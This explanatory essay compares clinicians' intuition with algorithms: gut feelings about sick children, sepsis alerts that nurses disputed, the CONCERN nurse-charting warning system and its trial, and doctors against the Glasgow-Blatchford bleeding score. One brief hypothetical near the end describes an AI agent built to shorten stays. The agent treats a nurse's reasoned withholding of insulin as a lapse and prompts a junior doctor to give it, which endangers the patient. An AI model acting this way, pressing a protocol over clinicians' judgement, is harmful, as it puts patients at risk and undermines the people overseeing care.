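That is surprising if intuition is a skill that grows with practice. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors have learned to include the same cues in their ordinary assessment. A junior doctor may feel uneasy about a child without knowing why, while a senior one notices that the child is drowsy, concludes that the illness looks serious, and records a clinical impression, with no separate gut feeling to report. If so, the finding is little evidence of which doctor is better at spotting sick children.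 It suggests, though, that doctors can make some of their tacit knowledge explicit by working out what bothered them, as the neonatal nurses did when researchers took them through past cases.

Earlier research that Van den Bruel and colleagues discuss suggests that gut feelings depend mainly on knowing what is normal, which GPs can learn from the many children they see with ordinary illnesses. They seem to have much less chance to learn what serious infection looks like, since they see it rarely and may not hear what happened next.

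### Small numbers and weaker results elsewhere

The likelihood ratio of 25.5 is based on two children. If the doctor had recorded no gut feeling about one of them, it would have been 12.7. The 95% confidence interval around 25.5 runs from 7.9 to 82, so for the same starting risk, the risk after a gut feeling could be anywhere from 1.4% to 13%. A next-day review would probably be worthwhile across that range, but the case for admission would depend on where the risk fell within it.

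Another difficulty is that doctors recorded the feeling at the end of the consultation, so it was not a pure first impression, and some may have recorded it after deciding to refer the child. Doctors referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, so hospital tests may have found infections in these children that went undetected in others. Van den Bruel and colleagues reply that the feeling was about as informative among children whose illness the doctors had judged not serious.

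A much larger English study found gut feeling less informative. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) analysed records of 8,377 children with a cough and a respiratory infection. Clinicians reported a gut feeling about 20% of them. Hospitals admitted 1.8% of these children for a respiratory infection within 30 days, compared with 0.7% of the rest, a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. After the researchers allowed for other features, including wheezing and skin drawing in around the ribs during breathing, gut feeling no longer predicted admission. It seems largely to have summarised signs that a formula could use directly.

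Even so, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 82% of the children they had a gut feeling about and 26% of the others. If the antibiotics prevented some admissions, the study would underestimate the feeling's value, although Turnbull and colleagues cite evidence that the antibiotics probably had little effect. More experienced clinicians reported gut feelings more often, the opposite of the Flemish result.

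Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues (2019), in *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, studied 162 feverish children at a hospital emergency department in Riga, Latvia. Doctors had a gut feeling about 23 of the 46 children with a serious bacterial infection and 19 of the 116 without one, a likelihood ratio of 3.1. The interval of 1.9 to 5.1 excludes 1, so the feeling was clearly associated with serious infection, though too weakly to settle a diagnosis. Urbane and colleagues nevertheless call it "not significantly predictive". The ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees, but the intervals overlap.

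The researchers also recorded whether doctors felt reassured that the illness would clear up by itself. Doctors felt this about 44 of 115 children without a serious infection (38%) and 2 of 46 with one (4.3%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the reported likelihood ratio of 8.8. This ratio is easy to misread because it refers to the absence of serious infection, so reassurance divided the odds of serious infection by 8.8.

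In Riga, 2 of the 46 children whom doctors felt reassured about (4%) had a serious infection. Coincidentally, the proportion was exactly the same in Flanders among children who gave doctors a gut feeling that something was wrong despite a reassuring assessment. A 4% risk was low for the Riga emergency department, where 28% of the children in the study had a serious infection, but high for general practice. If 4% was above the threshold for further checks, feeling reassured would not have justified sending a child in Riga home without them.

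| Setting | Children | Share with a gut feeling | Risk before the feeling | Risk with the feeling | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders, judged not seriously ill | 3,369 | 1.4% | 0.2% | 4.3% | 25.5 |
| England, cough and respiratory infection | 8,377 | 20% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 1.9 |
| Riga, fever in an emergency department | 162 | 26% | 28% | 55% | 3.1 |

The English study counted any admission for a respiratory infection, including bronchiolitis, croup and viral wheeze, which were not on the Flemish list of outcomes. The questions put to clinicians also differed, and English clinicians seem to have used "gut feeling" more broadly. If a feeling arises in a fifth of children without the condition, its likelihood ratio cannot exceed 5, even if it arises in every child with it.

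The Riga sample was small. Families waiting for blood tests were more likely to take part, and children with milder illness rarely did. Doctors had usually never met the child, so they could not tell whether the child was behaving unusually. They had a gut feeling about 23 of the infected children, and in 21 of these they had also noted a recognised warning sign, such as drowsiness or shortness of breath. Parents' belief that the illness was different had a likelihood ratio of only 1.4, perhaps because most parents who bring a child to an emergency department believe this.

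### Cancer and sepsis

Research on cancer also finds that gut feelings have some diagnostic value. *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, a 2020 review, pooled four studies and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were about four times as high when the GP had recorded a gut feeling, though results varied widely between studies. This odds ratio compares patients with and without a recorded gut feeling, so it is not directly comparable with the likelihood ratios in the table.

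In Spain, 155 GPs recorded their feelings about 1,487 patients for *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*. They felt alarm in 22% of consultations and reassurance in 75%. Alarm had a sensitivity of 59% for cancers diagnosed within two months, so the GPs had felt no alarm about roughly four in ten of the patients with these cancers. The likelihood ratio for alarm was therefore somewhat under 3. GPs also felt alarm more often about older patients and those with symptoms associated with cancer, and a risk score can include both age and symptoms. A gut feeling would justify overriding such a score only if it added information beyond these factors.

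GPs rely heavily on intuition to recognise sepsis, but that does not show how accurate their intuition is. In *Use of sepsis-related diagnostic criteria in primary care*, a survey of 206 Dutch GPs, 98% said they used gut feeling, while only 38% used the most popular set of formal criteria. *Diagnosing Sepsis in Primary Care*, a 2026 review, defends this reliance on the grounds that a GP who has known a patient for years can spot a small change from that patient's usual state, which a scoring system cannot do. The argument is plausible, but it applies less to a doctor meeting the patient for the first time.

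### A decision tree that begins with the feeling

Researchers also used the Flemish data to build a decision tree that includes the doctor's gut feeling. The first question is whether the doctor feels that something is wrong. If not, the doctor checks whether the child is struggling to breathe, then whether the temperature has reached about 40°C, and finally whether a child between 12 and 30 months old has diarrhoea. A yes to any question marks the child as possibly having a serious infection.

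Reassuring answers to the other questions therefore never override a doctor's worry, but a worrying answer can override a doctor's lack of worry. This fits the evidence from Flanders, where a gut feeling was informative but its absence was not. The tree also asks about temperature and diarrhoea, two signs that perhaps should have prompted gut feelings but did not. When the developers rebuilt the tree without the doctor's gut feeling, the parents' statement that this illness was different took its place.

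In the first outside test of the tree, *How well do clinical prediction rules perform in identifying serious infections*, Verbakel, Van den Bruel and colleagues (2013) used existing records and had to substitute a doctor's impression that the child looked sick for gut feeling. The tree's sensitivity was 90% in a general-practice setting where serious infections were uncommon, but 23% in a hospital setting where they were common.

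In a later study, *Validating a decision tree for serious infection* (2015), Verbakel, Lemiengre and colleagues asked doctors to use the tree's actual questions. The study followed 8,664 episodes of illness in Flanders, of which GPs saw 3,147. The tree flagged all 11 serious infections in general practice, including four that the doctors had not identified at the first visit. With so few cases, the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 71.5% to 100%, and none of the 11 children had sepsis or meningitis. The tree did worse in hospitals, flagging only about 70% of children with sepsis or meningitis in emergency departments.

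In general practice, the original tree flagged 23% of children. The researchers then rounded the cut-offs to make them easier to remember, which reduced this to 17% without missing any of the 11 infections. They chose the new cut-offs using the same children, so the improvement needs testing elsewhere. Even with the new cut-offs, only about 2% of flagged children had a serious infection, compared with 4% after a gut feeling in the earlier study. A risk this low again suits a quick test or a review better than admission.

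Verbakel, Burvenich and colleagues (2025) followed this approach in *A clinical decision tool including a decision tree, point-of-care testing of CRP*, which tested a decision tree combined with safety advice for parents and a rapid test for C-reactive protein (CRP), a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation. The trial enrolled 6,750 children, according to *Behavioural impact of antibiotic stewardship in children in primary care*, and mainly aimed to reduce antibiotic prescribing safely. Doctors could consider referral or more tests if the CRP level was 5 mg/L or higher. flanders.bio's *New approach can drastically reduce antibiotic prescription for children* reports unresolved questions about who will pay for the rapid test and the legal rules for using it outside hospitals. Because the trial tested the whole combination, it cannot show how much a doctor's gut feeling contributes.

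## Nurses' judgement about hospital patients: overruled by one alert, built into another

Nurses watch hospital patients more closely than doctors do, but they often have less authority to reject an algorithm's advice. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported on Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento. According to the summary in Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, an alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong and the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. She followed the protocol anyway and drew blood, which could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative.

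Beebe and the hospital disagreed about how much choice she had. She said nurses had to follow the protocol after a flag, she needed a doctor's approval to override it, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. UC Davis replied that it recommended the protocol but did not require it, and that it did not discipline nurses for overriding an algorithm unless they blatantly breached standards of care. It said a nurse who felt strongly that an alert made no sense should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor. On either account, a nurse who disagreed with an alert was expected to involve a doctor, while one who complied could draw the blood without doing so.

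The union National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said that AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it. The union campaigns on this issue, so the nurses who answered may not be typical.

The negative test suggests that Beebe was right about the diagnosis, but skipping the test could still have been a bad decision. If catching sepsis early did a patient 99 times as much good as a needless blood draw did harm, the action threshold would be 1%, so skipping the test would make sense only if the nurse was more than 99% sure that the patient did not have sepsis. Leukaemia makes it hard to be that sure. It can cause a false alarm by distorting the white blood cell count, which many sepsis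 criteria use, but it also weakens the body's defences, which makes a real infection more likely.

Beebe later told National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024) that the hospital's sepsis alerts, which come from the records company Epic, often flag the wrong patients and miss others. "I've sent people to ICU and that thing never went off," she said. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that Epic's model did worse in hospitals with more cancer patients. This gives Beebe's complaint some support, although the finding compares hospitals, not individual patients. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Epic replies that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with its model and that a newer version performs better.

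Scientific American also describes a case in which a sepsis protocol called for intravenous fluids, a riskier step than a blood test. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was helping in an emergency department when the system flagged an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The nurse in charge told him to start the fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys were failing, and refused because the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

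The catheter was a broken-leg cue, but it was no reason to doubt that the woman had sepsis. The alert may have been correct, and Hart objected to the standard treatment that followed from it. Nobody can know how the woman would have fared with the fluids.

In 2023 UC Davis also gave some cancer patients the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe says managers told nurses that it could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but the sensor didn't measure early signs of such a stroke like slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe attributes this to nurses already noticing the sickest patients sooner.

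E.C. Mitchell, a nurse at another Californian hospital, is on a rapid response team, which goes to patients who are getting worse. He told National Nurses United that he could spend close to an hour on false alerts, and that he finds the really sick patients by asking their nurses, "Any concerns about your patients?"

### Turning worry into a score

Nurses often recognise that a patient is deteriorating more through intuition than through routine vital signs, according to a review of earlier research, *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015). They may notice, for example, that a patient has grown paler while needing slightly more oxygen, or is taking longer to regain normal blood pressure after being turned in bed (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the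 CONCERN Early Warning System*). Yet the case for calling doctors because a nurse is concerned had long rested on expert opinion, which ranks low as evidence.

Nurses can also find it hard to justify a concern when the vital signs look normal. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, they record worries in comments throughout the electronic record, but colleagues rarely look at these comments. On a paper chart, a nurse could flag a concern by circling a number in red or putting a coloured sheet at the front.

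CONCERN, short for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), is an early-warning system that infers nurses' worry from their behaviour. Sarah Rossetti, a nurse and informatics researcher at Columbia University, led the work. For example, suppose a ward's policy is to check vital signs every six hours, but one patient seems slightly confused to a nurse, who starts checking every two hours, even overnight. The patient's heart rate is about 60 instead of the usual 90 or so, so the nurse also holds back a scheduled dose of metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart.

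Each of these decisions affects what is entered in the patient's record. Every hour, the software uses the past 24 hours of data to estimate the patient's risk of deterioration over the next 24. It relies mainly on the timing and type of the entries, and to a small extent on phrases in nurses' notes, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *New Early Warning System Integrates Nurse Surveillance Patterns* (2025). The estimate appears as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list that nurses and doctors see when they log in. They can open the icon to see which factors raised the score and how the score has changed over the past three days.

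The icon does not interrupt anyone's work or trigger a compulsory protocol. A doctor who sees it turn red may visit the patient, ask the nurse what is wrong, order tests, arrange a transfer or do nothing. Unlike with the sepsis alert that Beebe described, nobody needs permission to disagree with the icon.

The nurse in this example was already worried, so the icon tells the nurse little and is mainly useful for informing the doctor. A tool meant to detect illness before staff do is weaker if it similarly depends on their suspicions. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Epic's sepsis model may be "cribbing" from doctors' suspicions. If a model raises its estimate because a doctor already suspects sepsis, the estimate gives that doctor no new evidence.

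The developers trained CONCERN on 217,166 hospital stays and report accuracy above 97%. Deterioration is rare, so a model that never warned anyone would also be right most of the time. Rossetti's slides, *Nurse-Driven, Human-Centered AI* (2026), give more useful figures. On ordinary wards, 81% of the model's warnings were correct and it caught 64% of deteriorations. In intensive care, 43% were correct and it caught 59%. The team says CONCERN can warn up to 42 hours earlier than other systems, but Becker's Hospital Review cites initial results showing a lead of five to 26 hours over traditional methods.

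### A trial on 74 hospital units

Rossetti and colleagues then tested whether showing the score to staff helped patients, in a trial at four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in April 2025 as *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration*. A computer randomly assigned 37 units to display CONCERN and 37 to continue with usual care, and each health system ran the trial for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. Randomising whole units suits a tool that a team shares, because a nurse or doctor who saw the score for some patients might treat the others differently.

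The analysis included 60,893 adult hospital stays of more than 24 hours. The researchers excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders.

| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 encounters) | Usual care (27,869 encounters) | Adjusted ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532 to 0.778) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861 to 0.993) |
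| Cardiac or respiratory arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (0.658 to 1.080) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093 to 1.426) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.914 (0.902 to 0.926) |

The ratios for the first four outcomes are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur among patients still at risk. The ratio of 0.644 for death means the risk was 35.6% lower with CONCERN. The risk of sepsis was 7.5% lower, though its interval only just excludes no effect. Unanticipated transfers to intensive care were 24.9% more likely. There was no clear difference in arrests or in readmissions within 30 days.

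The reported 11.2% reduction in length of stay does not match the other figures. The adjusted ratio of 0.914 and the average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours both give a reduction of 8.6%. By either percentage, patients on CONCERN units went home more than half a day sooner on average.

The trial recorded about 5.5 deaths per 1,000 encounters with CONCERN and 9.5 with usual care. A difference of four deaths per 1,000 is very large for an alert shown as a coloured icon, so the way the researchers counted deaths deserves scrutiny.

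The paper describes these as deaths that were the patient's "first negative event", and the totals suggest that each encounter was counted under only one outcome. In the CONCERN group, the deaths, sepsis cases, arrests, transfers and 30,754 live discharges add up to exactly 33,024, and the usual-care figures also match their total. A patient who moved to intensive care and died there a week later would seem to count as a transfer and not as a death. If so, the 35.6% reduction does not cover all deaths in hospital, and moving more dying patients to intensive care could lower the number of deaths counted without preventing any.

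Excluding patients with do-not-resuscitate orders could have a similar effect. If a red icon led a doctor to discuss resuscitation earlier, and the patient chose such an order before any other recorded event, the analysis would leave the patient out. Deaths on CONCERN units would then look rarer even if just as many patients died.

The two groups also differed somewhat at the start. Usual-care patients were about a year older and had slightly more long-term illness. The usual-care group included 12 intensive care units, and the CONCERN group included nine. The researchers adjusted for age, long-term illness and time in intensive care, which barely changed the result for deaths. They did not adjust for severity of illness on arrival, as measured by vital signs or blood tests.

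Patients often moved between CONCERN and usual-care units. The researchers assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift, which blurs the comparison. Because of these moves, they also dropped a planned analysis comparing units before and after the system's introduction. Staff knew which units had the score. COVID-19 delayed the trial at one site. Rossetti is a named inventor on a patent application for the technology, so a trial by an independent team would be valuable.

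### Why more patients went to intensive care

The researchers think unanticipated transfers to intensive care increased because CONCERN led doctors to transfer patients earlier, while treatment could still change the outcome. If so, some of the extra transfers were of patients who would otherwise have died on the ward or been transferred too late. Without this explanation, the increase might look like harm, because an unanticipated transfer often means that a patient has got worse on a ward.

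Extra transfers cannot explain the whole fall in deaths. The CONCERN group had about 1.8 more transfers and four fewer deaths per 1,000 encounters, so even if every extra transfer had saved a life, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain unexplained. Doctors may have sooner transferred patients who would have gone to intensive care anyway, or treated patients earlier on the ward. Extra transfers alone could have caused the counting method to miss at most about 1.8 deaths per 1,000 encounters, although doctors may also have transferred a different mix of patients.

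Rossetti reports that among 100 patients in the CONCERN group who went to intensive care before a confirmed diagnosis of sepsis, 54 had a rise in their score during the previous 48 hours. All those who died were transferred at least 36 hours after their score changed. The odds of death rose by a factor of 1.28 with each hour of delay. That estimate cannot hold over long periods, since a 12-hour delay would multiply the odds by about 19. The analysis was also small and not randomised, so doctors may have waited longest with patients whose illness was hardest to recognise or treat.

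Some of the extra transfers were probably unnecessary and took intensive care beds that other patients might have needed. Peter Liu, who reviewed the trial for the medical newsletter JournalFeed, admired the results but advised hospitals to add intensive care capacity before adopting the system.

### How much charting adds to vital signs

The trial compared usual care with a package that included the score, its display and staff training, so it cannot show whether nurses' worry made the difference or whether another good warning score would have worked as well.

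*Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, including Rossetti, 2026) examined the worry signal separately. It used the records of 63,285 intensive care patients, 5.4% of whom died or had a cardiac arrest, from a database covering 208 US hospitals. Predictions used data recorded between 36 and 12 hours before death, arrest or discharge.

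One method was the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), which gives points for abnormal blood pressure, heart rate, breathing, temperature and consciousness. Another used only how often nurses recorded observations, not the values they recorded. A third combined the two. The researchers summarised performance with the F-measure, which is high only when a model catches many of the patients who deteriorate and raises few false alarms.

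| Information used | Share of deteriorating patients caught | Share of warnings that were correct | F-measure | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs (MEWS) | 24% | 12% | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| Frequency of charting | 23% | 19% | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.25 | 0.71 |

How often nurses checked a patient was about as informative as what they found. A model using vital signs alone gave about seven false alarms for each correct warning, and one that also used the frequency of checks gave about three. Even the combined model missed 72% of the patients who deteriorated, so a reassuring result would have been a poor reason to dismiss a nurse's concern.

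The comparison probably overstates how much charting adds to vital signs. MEWS is a fixed points score, whereas Wan and colleagues fitted the combined model to the data, so it could weight each vital sign better. Some of the improvement over MEWS could therefore come from the fitting rather than from the nurses. The charting model was also fitted to the data, so the results are better evidence that vital signs add something to charting than of the reverse.

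Frequent charting does not necessarily mean that a nurse is privately worried, either. A patient on a drug that supports blood pressure needs frequent readings whatever the nurse feels, and a patient who will go home in 12 hours needs few. The study compared patients 12 hours from going home with patients 12 hours from death or cardiac arrest, who are easier to tell apart than the patients a nurse sees on a normal shift. It covered only intensive care, and it used a simpler model than the trial did because the database did not include the time of day or the day of the week.

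*Documentation-derived nursing process indicators and in-hospital outcomes*, a 2026 study of heart-attack patients who had a procedure to open a blocked artery, also found that adding nursing records improved prediction, raising the AUC from 0.71 to 0.76. The researchers called the gain clinically modest and did not think it was enough to guide care. *Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* found that the messages clinicians send each other predicted deterioration in ways that standard scores did not capture. A nurse's message to a doctor expresses concern more deliberately than an extra blood pressure reading does.

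### What would break the signal

CONCERN works only if nurses' charting varies with their concern. If a sensor like the BioButton recorded every patient's heart rate each minute, the number of readings would no longer show which patients a nurse had chosen to check. Software that listens at the bedside and writes the notes could have the same effect. Rossetti expects AI to change how nurses work and record care, which would change the data that models like hers receive.

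A new hospital rule could hide a nurse's worry without any AI. If managers required vital signs every two hours for every patient, an anxious nurse's two-hourly checks would look like routine care. Looser rules might have the opposite effect. When hospitals relaxed charting requirements during the pandemic, busy nurses kept recording essential observations such as vital signs but wrote down less about standard care, such as repositioning patients. A larger share of the remaining entries presumably reflected nurses' own decisions.

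Nurses may also change their behaviour once they know that software is scoring it. A nurse who sees a red icon may check the patient more often, and the extra checks could keep the icon red even if the patient is improving. Nurses might also add readings to raise the score and get a doctor to come sooner, or delay entering them because they dislike being monitored. The original trial plan allowed the team to update the model every three months for this reason. Rossetti and colleagues checked the model's performance after the first site had begun using it and decided it needed no update, but that does not show how nurses would behave after several years.

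Staff shortages are also a risk, because a nurse with too many patients may be worried about one of them but have no time for extra checks. The icon could then stay green, and a doctor might take that as a reason to ignore the nurse's phone call. The trial took place during widespread staff shortages, and its results suggest that the signal was still useful on average.

Software can also misread a nurse's decision to withhold treatment. Rossetti gives the hypothetical example of a patient with diabetes whose meal is late. The nurse gives the patient crackers and withholds the scheduled insulin, because insulin without food could lower the patient's blood sugar dangerously. The record shows the missed dose but not the nurse's reason for overriding the protocol. An AI agent meant to shorten hospital stays treats the missed dose as a lapse and advises a junior doctor to follow the protocol.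 The doctor gives the insulin, and the patient's blood sugar falls to a critical level.

Hospitals could instead ask nurses directly whether they are worried. Patient Safety Solutions notes that an expanded version of MEWS introduced in the Netherlands in 2009 included the nurse's level of concern. The nurses' answers would still be available if charting were automated, but nurses would have one more thing to record. A nurse who cannot explain a worry may also hesitate to report it, but will probably still go back to check on the patient.

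## Bleeding patients in the emergency room: do doctors know more than the score?

We can find out whether clinicians have knowledge that the software lacks by asking them if they are worried, or by studying their past decisions. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) examines past decisions about patients who came to an emergency department with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, meaning sudden bleeding in the gut. The emergency doctor has to admit these patients or send them home, often without knowing where the blood is coming from. Passing a camera into the stomach or bowel usually reveals the source, but it is invasive and expensive, especially at short notice.

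### A score with nine inputs

The Glasgow-Blatchford Score helps doctors decide which bleeding patients can go home. Researchers in the United Kingdom developed it in 2000 from the records of 1,748 patients, according to *Risk stratification and scoring systems in upper and lower gastrointestinal bleeding*. It uses four measurements (blood urea, haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure and pulse), four yes-or-no facts (heart failure, liver disease, fainting, and black stools containing digested blood) and the patient's sex, which affects how many points a low haemoglobin earns. Totals run from 0 to 23. American and international guidelines advise that patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home and have any further tests as outpatients.

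The score leaves out the patient's age and medicines. Blood thinners make severe bleeding more likely, and Alur and colleagues note that a hospital may have no record that a patient takes them, particularly if the patient has rarely seen a doctor. The emergency doctor can ask. Taking a blood thinner raises the risk but doesn't make the score meaningless, so it is not a broken-leg cue. *Evaluation and treatment of gastrointestinal bleeding in patients taking anticoagulants* still recommends the cut-off of 1 for bleeding in the upper gut, alongside the patient's clinical condition.

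The study covered 3,617 patients at three hospitals in one academic health system between 2014 and 2018. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as justified if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as a mistake if the patient died or came back bleeding within 30 days. By these criteria, about 42% of the patients needed the hospital. The researchers then compared the doctors' decisions with a hypothetical rule of admitting everyone above a given score.

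| Rule | Share admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Accuracy is a poor guide here because the most accurate rule in the table would send home 27% of the patients who needed the hospital. The guideline cut-off of 1 is a fairer comparison with the doctors. In 1,000 patients like these, it would lead to about 52 fewer needless admissions than the doctors' decisions, but would send home about four more patients who should have stayed. A hospital would prefer the doctors' decisions if it considered missing a patient more than about 12 times as harmful as a needless admission. The published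 sensitivities are rounded, so the number of extra missed patients could be anywhere from almost none to about eight.

These disagreements were not necessarily overrides, because the comparison does not separate doctors who had calculated the score from those who had not.

### How a less accurate doctor can know more

Meehl and his successors showed that formulas usually match or beat clinicians, and a hospital might conclude from a table like this that it should let the score decide. Alur and colleagues use a small model to show why that doesn't follow. Let Y be how badly the patient will do, and suppose that

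Y = X + U + chance

where X is the risk that the recorded inputs reveal and U is the risk that only the doctor can see, such as an unrecorded blood thinner. The best an algorithm can do without U is to predict X. The doctor sees both X and U but uses them crudely, noticing only whether each is high (+1) or low (−1):

Doctor's forecast = sign(X) + sign(U) + inconsistency

Two patients have the same X of 0.2, but one has a U of 0.5 and the other a U of −0.5. Leaving chance aside, their outcomes are 0.7 and −0.3. The algorithm predicts 0.2 for both, so it is wrong by 0.5 for each. A doctor whose judgement is consistent that day forecasts 2 for the first patient and 0 for the second, and is wrong by 1.3 and 0.3. The doctor's errors are larger on average, but only the doctor can tell which patient is in more danger.

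Alur and colleagues simulated many such patients, with X spread evenly between −2 and 2, U spread evenly between −1 and 1, and both random terms drawn from a bell curve with variance 1. The algorithm's mean squared error was 1.33 and the doctor's was 2.67, no better than predicting the average outcome for every patient. Rescaling the doctor's forecasts to fit the outcomes as closely as possible only reduced their error to 1.92. The forecasts were still useful, because a formula that started with X and adjusted for whether the doctor's forecast was higher or lower than X alone would suggest could reduce the algorithm's error from 1.33 to about 1.21.

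A second doctor might ignore U and forecast sign(X) plus inconsistency. With these numbers, that doctor's mean squared error is also 2.67. Only the first doctor could improve the algorithm, but nobody could tell which doctor that was by comparing their accuracy.

### Swapping the doctors' decisions

Alur and colleagues therefore needed a test that did not depend on accuracy. They began by sorting each measurement into the score's bands and pairing patients who matched on all nine inputs. An algorithm restricted to those inputs has to give the same output for both patients in a pair, but a doctor may admit one and discharge the other.

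For each pair, a computer gave the two decisions a 50% chance of being swapped and left the outcomes unchanged. The researchers counted the mistakes in the shuffled records and repeated the process 1,000 times. The real records should contain about as many mistakes as the shuffled ones if doctors treat identical-looking patients differently for no good reason, and fewer if the doctors know something relevant.

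Most swaps make no difference, because the doctors made the same decision about both patients or both had the same outcome. In the remaining pairs, a swap creates two mistakes, a missed patient and a needless admission, if the doctors admitted the patient who did badly and sent home the one who did well. It removes two mistakes if they did the reverse.

Among 1,000 identical pairs, 42 swaps increased the error and 2 reduced it. If doctors had been guessing, each of those 44 swaps would have been equally likely to increase or reduce the error, and the chance of a split at least this favourable to them would be about 6 in 100 billion. The result holds however much worse someone considers a missed patient than a needless admission, because each of the 44 swaps either adds one of each or removes one of each.

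The score groups haemoglobin levels into bands, but doctors see the exact figure, so some of their apparent insight might come from differences within a band. When Alur and colleagues matched patients on the exact measurements instead, no two were identical. Among the 1,000 closest pairs, 36 swaps increased the error and 6 reduced it, so rounding does not seem to explain much of the doctors' apparent insight.

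The test cannot identify what the doctors knew. They may have noticed something visible only at the bedside, such as how pale a patient looked, or considered the patient's age, which any hospital computer has on file, or the likely source of the bleeding. Guidelines recommend the Glasgow-Blatchford Score for bleeding in the upper gut, but the study also included bleeding in the lower gut, so the doctors were compared with a score used partly outside its usual range.

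### When admission creates the outcome

A more serious problem is that the decision to admit can affect the recorded outcome. Only admitted patients can have an urgent procedure in hospital, and having one counts as proof that the admission was justified. If a patient with the same bleed goes home and recovers, the discharge counts as correct.

Suppose doctors tossed coins to decide whom to admit, and 30% of admitted patients had a procedure, while only 10% of similar patients sent home died or came back, because many bleeds stop without treatment. If we paired each admitted patient with a similar one sent home, only the admitted patient would have a recorded bad outcome in 27% of pairs, and only the patient sent home would have one in 7%. These doctors would therefore appear to have useful knowledge under the swap test, even though they chose at random.

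Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for the effect a doctor's decision may have on the patient's outcome. They argue that this is less of a problem in the hospitals they studied because a gastroenterologist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided whether an admitted patient needed a procedure. They also tracked readmissions, but only within the same health system, so a patient who was sent home and then treated for bleeding at a hospital outside it would wrongly count as a safe discharge.

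Only a large bias could produce a split of 42 to 2 by itself. If 30% of the admitted patients had procedures, only about 2% of similar patients sent home could have come to recorded harm. For bias alone to explain this, either nearly all the procedures must have been for bleeds that would have settled anyway, or many patients must have gone to other hospitals. It seems more likely that the doctors knew something extra, but the split probably exaggerates how much.

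The definition of a justified admission also leaves out blood transfusion, which the score was meant to predict. A patient who needed only a transfusion would count as a needless admission, so some of the 86% whom doctors admitted may have benefited more than the table shows.

### Choosing which patients need a doctor's opinion

Doctors have extra information on average, but a hospital also needs to know which patients to ask them about. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) addressed this problem with the same patients in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*. They used 2,893 patients to develop a method and kept 724 aside to test it. Sorting the 2,893 by the nine inputs produced 669 groups of patients with identical values, most containing only a handful of people. These groups are too small to show where the doctors' judgement helps, which is Meehl's difficulty with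 narrow reference classes again.

Alur and colleagues replaced identical patients with patients whom no simple model can usefully tell apart. They call a group indistinguishable if, for every model f in a chosen family,

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

within that group. Cov is the covariance, a measure of how closely two quantities rise and fall together, and α is a small tolerance. In other words, once a patient is in the group, none of those models' predictions says much more about how the patient will do. The chosen family was decision trees that ask at most three questions in a row, such as whether the score is above 5 and then whether the patient has fainted. The method reduced the 669 groups to seven.

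Within such a group, any substantial link between the doctor's decision and the outcome is information that those trees have not captured. Alur and colleagues prove that a simple formula using the doctor's decision then has a squared error lower than that of any model in the family by at least 4 × Cov(doctor's decision, outcome)² − 2α. The 2α allows for the groups being only approximately indistinguishable, and the 4 arises because a yes-or-no decision has a variance of at most a quarter. If the doctor's decision is unrelated to the outcome in some group, the formula gives it no weight there.

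The doctors' decisions were still correlated with outcomes within some of the seven groups, but using them in the predictions for all patients barely improved accuracy. On the 724 test patients, the mean squared error was 0.1442 without them and 0.1362 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

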